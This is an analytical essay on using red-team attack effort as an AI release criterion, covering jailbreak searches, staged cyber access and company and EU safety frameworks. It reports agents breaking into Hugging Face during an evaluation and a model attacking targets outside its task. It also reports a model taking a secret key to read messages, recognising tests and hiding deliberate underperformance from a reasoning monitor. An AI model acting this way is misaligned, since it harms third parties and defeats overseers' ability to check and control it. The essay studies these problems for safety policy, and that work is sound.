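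OpenAI also used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about a million dollars. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the search found, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per jailbreak. Much of the computing may also have gone into attacking versions that OpenAI later repaired, and those hours are weak evidence of how well the released version resists jailbreaks.

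OpenAI's figure of 200,000 hours for Astra covers one part of the search and excludes the computing used by the models attacking it. The smaller number therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less. The attacking models could also see Astra's reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

These searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI fixed them and wrote that it was still testing the fixes against new and adapted attacks. The system card does not report how the fixes performed before launch. There was better evidence of progress against older jailbreaks, since no previously reported jailbreak or systematic variation on one produced a qualifying exploit.

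The four private organisations had help that ordinary users lack, including feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model capable enough to carry it out. For cyber attacks, OpenAI measured that capability on a set of exploit-writing tasks. None of the organisations found a qualifying jailbreak, which is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence is hard to judge without knowing how many hours they spent. If each organisation's whole campaign counts as one independent trial, as in Kaur's framework, four failures show with 95% confidence only that a similar fifth team would have less than a 53% chance of success.

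The change of testers also makes it hard to compare Astra with its predecessors. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports the UK institute's tests of the model's own behaviour, but no attempt by the institute to jailbreak it. The drop from a jailbreak in every round to none may therefore reflect better safeguards, less effective testers or both.

Two other comparisons favour Astra. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, both without the classifiers that protect the released products. OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, although half came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training. In a second test, attackers adapted over several turns, and OpenAI plotted the chance that a model withstands all of *n* attempts. This curve is nearly the security function R(e) that Littlewood and colleagues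 proposed, with attempts as the unit of effort. Astra, again tested without its classifiers, did better than earlier models.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its answers to the rest may have been harmless, since the answers vary in risk and SecureBio's standard may differ from OpenAI's.

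### Access to Astra in stages

OpenAI divided access to Astra's cyber abilities among four groups, which differ mainly in how much the company knows about the user.

| Group | Access to cyber help | How users enter the group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk accounts | Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence | OpenAI's systems flag the account |
| General users | full production safeguards | ordinary sign-up |
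| Daybreak Blue | more help with authorised defensive work | organisations apply; individuals verify their identity |
| Alpha testers | advanced cyber work, ahead of Daybreak Blue | OpenAI selects a small group |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with full production safeguards. Daybreak Blue, the more permissive version for defenders, was to follow the alpha testers, with access expanding in phases. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring an exploit to prove a vulnerability was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

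OpenAI published no threshold in hours, attempts, money or success rates for moving from one stage to the next. It described the conditions for wider access only in general terms, as more precise safeguards and stronger verification, accountability and monitoring. An individual user's access depends on proof of identity and extra account security. The time a red team needs to jailbreak the standard version is a poor measure of Daybreak Blue's safety margin, because an attacker who gets hold of a trusted account starts with most of the blocks on exploit writing already removed.

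For Daybreak Blue, the relevant measure is the effort needed to steal a trusted account or pass the identity checks. OpenAI makes the extra security compulsory because its threat model includes compromised trusted accounts, but it has not published a red-team result for either route.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards may interrupt general users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

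### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, according to Fortune (2026). The evaluation required the agents to exploit assigned targets, which did not include Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have predicted the break-in from its long search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, because jailbreaks make a model obey harmful requests and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

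The UK institute tested for this kind of behaviour by giving Astra a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it went beyond the assignment and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When one added instruction ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

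The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports a later, worse result. Astra's attack rate was 29.2% with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test had ranked the models the other way round. It gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have had the higher rate in the UK tests because the institute counted completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness, and Astra is the more able model. Or good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that the model's zero score in OpenAI's test does not show that it would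 respect every boundary in real use.

Attack effort has no meaning for these results because nobody is trying to elicit anything. The 12% rate converts to an average of about eight runs per attack, but those runs are not effort spent by an attacker. Needing many attempts deters people who want a jailbreak, whereas a user with an ordinary task has no reason to stop after seven runs. The safety margin is also undefined, since there is no attacker whose patience the required effort could exceed.

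Testers measure a rate per opportunity, so the total risk also depends on the number of opportunities. At 0.4%, the lower of the rates on the OpenAI card, a thousand independent tasks like those in the institute's test would produce at least one attack 98% of the time. Few ordinary tasks resemble that test, so OpenAI also estimated a rate for everyday work. It had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged 34 of these runs (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission.

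If users gave Astra a million such tasks a day, a rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 incidents of this kind daily. The simulation produced no flags at the most severe level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to one in 18,000, or about 55 a day. OpenAI cautions that work inside the company differs from what customers do, so these rates are better for comparing two models than for predicting incidents.

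Staged access protects less against attacks that no user requested than against misuse. Vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, but a model can exceed its instructions while working for a well-meaning user. Limiting access still reduces the number of tasks in which this could happen, but security professionals probably give the model more work that resembles the institute's test than other users do, and Daybreak Blue removes some of the blocks that might stop an attack.

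OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. It also uses a monitoring system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs while Astra works instead of approving each step, so some harm can occur before it intervenes. How much depends on how quickly the monitor reacts, which OpenAI has not published.

### Models that recognise a test

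A measured rate is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra recognised tests so often and testing lasted only three days.

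Suppose that a model recognises a share w of the test runs and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share q of all runs, its rate when it suspects nothing is

q / (1 − w).

With w at 50.6%, the true rate is about twice the measured one, which would rarely change a decision. If the model recognises 99% of the runs, the true rate is a hundred times the measured one. When testers see no misbehaviour, the formula gives zero whatever w is, but a higher w makes that result weaker evidence. If the model recognised 990 of a thousand clean runs, the thousand are no stronger evidence than ten clean runs it didn't recognise.

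Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute could not yet tell and was running further experiments. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones by mistake.

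OpenAI tried to correct for models recognising that they were being tested in its simulation of everyday coding work. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is good evidence that test recognition does not explain Astra's advantage, provided that models mention it in their reasoning when they recognise a test.

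That assumption is less secure with Astra than with earlier models, because Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, in a single step, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also control what its reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told both models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI does not claim that Astra deceives its testers unprompted, but it concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform in secret. Such underperformance could distort the capability tests that determine whether a model is High or Critical.

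More realistic tests would reduce the problem. In OpenAI's coding simulation, a judging model compared each simulated task with the original and labeled the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Rare, dangerous situations are harder to simulate convincingly because there are no ordinary records of them to copy.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of test results stopping an OpenAI release, and those results concerned the model's own behaviour rather than the effort needed to jailbreak it.

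OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and that model's system card included the institute's 12% figure. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions or what rate the company would have accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the newer model was or whether the company had become stricter. OpenAI also requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely, but it has not published the pass mark for those either.

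By 24 November, the updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included system cards for a specialised GPT-6 Cyber and for GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

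## Release criteria in company frameworks and law

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum attack effort that safeguards must withstand before a release, and its main competitors also rely mostly on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company only to classifiers at least as good as its first ones. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), developers argue for their safeguards in a safety case. xAI (2025) announced quantitative thresholds, including a limit on how many prohibited requests a model may answer, but xAI (2026) no longer gives that limit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to leave a safety margin but lets them choose its size.

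| Document | What the safeguards must achieve | Required figure | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | risk is acceptable, with an appropriate safety margin | none | the company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | none | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
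| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | a safety case shows that severe risks are acceptably low | left to the safety case | a corporate governance body |
| xAI, August 2025 | the model rarely answers restricted requests | under 1 in 20 | xAI |
| xAI, June 2026 | risk is acceptable, with a "margin of security" | none | xAI, by "overall judgment" |

### The safety margin in the EU Code

The Code is voluntary. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the large-scale risks it poses, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

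Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", its own risk tiers, and the safeguards each tier would require. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable and set in advance, but that companies choose how much risk they accept.

In the Code, a safety margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk. It is therefore neither a measure of attack effort nor a band of blocked requests. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

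- the sources of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment, for example because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do
- the effectiveness of the safeguards, because attackers may circumvent or disable them

The Code requires only that the safety margin be appropriate and does not prescribe a number, though the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the company's task as quantifying the margin. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, also asks for "appropriate safety margins" in its template framework based on the Code.

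A company could derive a numerical safety margin from its red-team results. In the worked example for Clymer's uplift model, safeguards that made attackers spend seven hours per request reduced the risk by 73%. If attackers needed only half that time, the reduction would be 48% and the risk almost twice the estimate. To allow for an error of that size, the company should release the model only if the estimated risk is at most about half the acceptable level. To allow for the safeguards failing completely, it should require an estimate of at most 27% of that level. A company could defend either margin as appropriate, but the stricter one would block some releases that the other allows.

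According to BCLP, another law firm, signatories must send the AI Office a safety report on the model before the model goes on the market. They also give the office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of adopting it. The office can therefore check the evidence against the company's own criteria. But according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, signatories make the go/no-go decision themselves, based on whether they deem the risks acceptable.

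### xAI's answer rate

xAI's August 2025 framework came closest to a measurable release criterion. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. The post criticizes xAI for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

Whether Grok 4.5 met the old 5% limit could depend on which of the two readings applies. Its safeguards blocked most of FAR.AI's plain biological requests, so it could have met the limit on those if the model itself refused most of the rest. But each of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks got answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 15 times the limit.

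Even if measured with jailbreaks included, a 5% answer rate would give an attacker a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 independent tries. The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong calls such thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety.

The xAI framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 sets no maximum answer rate. xAI still requires evaluations before public release and tests its models against public and non-public jailbreaks. It treats red-teaming by human experts as additional evidence for an "overall judgment" and names no outside party that checks its safeguard tests. The old limit was badly specified, but an outsider could have used red-team results to argue in July that Grok 4.5 exceeded it. The same results do not contradict any commitment xAI makes in the new framework.

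### Anthropic's comparison with its first classifiers

Anthropic's promise about its classifiers applies to models that could help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. The company could test whether it has kept the promise by having the same red team attack the old and new classifiers. Differences in the testers' skill would largely cancel out, which is an advantage over a criterion based on a fixed number of hours.

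However, Anthropic does not specify which early version it means. The prototype in the invited trial withstood all attempts at a universal jailbreak, the version in the public demonstration did not, and the version released with Claude Opus 4 differed from both.

A comparison with an old system also doesn't account for attackers becoming more capable. If new tools let them break both the old and the new classifiers in a tenth of the time, Anthropic would still have kept its promise, because the new classifiers would be as robust as the old ones. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

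Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, and it expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it will. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require safeguards that are hard to bypass "reliably, sustainably".

If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic recommends making it unlikely that even a well-resourced group could reliably jailbreak it. Its example is a group with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. This at least describes the attackers of concern, which is necessary for calculating a safety margin.

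Anthropic once required itself to keep a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and a dangerous capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024. The current policy also sets no fixed list of controls for more capable future models, because Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid".

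### Who checks the evidence

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

Anthropic publishes these assessments as Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis for a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the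 report. A third party also checks each year that Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge whether the results were good enough.

A red-team result on biological safeguards could therefore support a release without any outsider having to review it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds that the roadmap and Risk Reports still rest largely on self-reporting. GovAI nevertheless prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it won't follow.

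Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a procedure in which staff improve safeguards and develop a safety case alongside them. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes the framework's new capability levels but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

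American state law adds transparency requirements but sets no minimum level of resistance to attack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which xAI (2025) cited in its December framework, requires large developers to publish how they assess their safeguards and how they use third parties to do so, but lets them decide what standard the safeguards must meet.

Experts have long favoured outside tests before release. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that third-party audits would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey does not settle how thoroughly an auditor would have to test safeguards. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually have.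 It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence.

### For and against a fixed number

With a fixed threshold, developers would know how much testing to plan for, and customers would know when they might lose access to a model. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, neither Anthropic nor the government could cite an agreed level of attack resistance.

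A shared threshold would also make companies easier to compare. Anthropic, which opposes fixed lists of controls, concedes that developers may have very different views of how to assess and mitigate risk well. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's argument is adequate. Until they do, readers cannot tell whether the risk one company calls "acceptable" is far higher than what another would accept.

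The best argument for a threshold is that a company can set it before anyone knows the result. After a red team breaks a model in six hours, a company eager to release it can easily find reasons why six hours is enough. Anthropic set a test in advance in February 2026, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). Its goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together, and it would judge success by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

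Anthropic declared in October that it had met the goal. Its automated system was tested on eight questions against three generations of biological classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic made the judgement itself, and the 24 results are not independent because they reuse the same eight questions. But readers know what the company had promised, and the result was not close.

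The same result is also strong evidence against a permanent threshold. The automated system needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. Even against a two-week bounty, that is at least seven times as fast in calendar time. Attackers may lack Anthropic's computing power or its knowledge of the classifiers, but their tools are improving too. A requirement of 50 expert hours, set when people did most of the work, would indicate a much smaller safety margin once a program could do the same work over a weekend.

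Critics can also point out that companies would tune their safeguards to the test. Hidden requests, as in Clymer's safety case, reduce this problem, but they don't reduce the incentive to hire weak testers. If the threshold is 30 hours and an expert team would break the model in 10, a developer could still pass by hiring a team that needs 40.

These problems don't justify having no numerical threshold. Thresholds can have an expiry date, test requests can stay secret, and someone other than the developer can choose the testers. A harder problem is that nobody knows how many hours of red-teaming correspond to an acceptable risk, because that depends on guesses about attackers. But a company that approves a release without a threshold has to make the same guesses and doesn't show them. Publishing a threshold would let others argue about whether the guesses were reasonable, as long as the company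 did not present it as proof that the model was safe.

### What a usable criterion would specify

A number such as "50 hours" is too ambiguous to serve as a criterion on its own. The following hypothetical example, for biological misuse, shows the choices a developer or regulator would have to make.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | help with acquiring, producing or spreading biological weapons, through the public app and the API |
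| Success bar | one method that gets answers to three quarters of 72 hidden requests, about as accurate as those of an unprotected model |
| Tester skill | each team has first broken a reference system with similar classifiers |
| Access | ordinary accounts; testers keep working after a ban, but the time to replace the account counts |
| Budget | 160 hours and $20,000 of computing per team |
| Independent teams | ten, chosen by an outside body, which do not share ideas |
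| Retest date | after six months, or sooner if the model, the safeguards or the available attack tools change substantially |
| Action after a failure | no general release until the developer has repaired the safeguards and new teams have tested them |

In cybersecurity, it is harder to define the domain and what counts as a successful break. Anthropic classes penetration testing and gaining unauthorised access to computers as high-risk activities, but both are also part of ordinary security work. For Fable 5, it expected to block them until it had a better way to give access only to known good actors. A release criterion would have to state whether such help counts as a break when the user is a legitimate professional. It should also cover narrow jailbreaks.

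The budget should follow from the attackers of concern and the date of the next test. If those attackers would spend R hours at launch, and improving tools halve the effort an attack takes every h months, safeguards tested now need to withstand

B = R × 2^(t/h)

hours of work to remain adequate for t months. With R at 80 hours and both h and t at six months, B is 160 hours, the budget in the example. If the next test were a year away, each team would need 320 hours. Nobody has measured h reliably, so a regulator would have to assume a value and revise it as new results came in.

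Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and xAI carries out a full risk assessment at least once a year. Signatories of the EU Code must reassess their framework within 12 months, or earlier if they have reason to think their safeguards have become materially less effective. A calendar date alone is a poor trigger for reassessment, because an attack tool released a week after a test can make the result obsolete.

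The number of teams determines how much a pass proves. If ten independent teams all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of similar teams would succeed with the same budget. To bring this figure below 10%, it would need 29 teams, all failing. They would work 4,640 hours, almost exactly the estimated total in Anthropic's invited trial. At an assumed $150 an hour, their wages would total about $700,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. Finding 29 skilled, independent teams would be much harder. OpenAI used four outside organisations to look for jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra.

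A strict rule can also hurt developers by blocking a model that few teams can break. If one team in ten could break a model within the budget, all ten teams would fail only 35% of the time, so the criterion would block the model in about two cases out of three. A regulator that considered a 10% success rate acceptable might want to test more teams and allow one or two breaks.

A red-team effort figure works as a release criterion only if the framework specifies what the company must do when a model fails it, and current frameworks leave this largely open. The EU Code requires a company to add safeguards and reassess the risks if they are not acceptable. xAI lists options that it "may" use, such as limiting features to trusted users. Anthropic commits to delaying a model only in certain situations, for example when it has a significant lead in developing a model that can largely automate AI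 research and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

The criterion must also limit repeated attempts. In the example, a developer whose repairs achieved nothing would still have a 35% chance of passing each time it hired ten new teams. Over three rounds, its chance of passing at least once would be 72%. The developer should therefore publish every round, including the failures, and face more teams in each new round.
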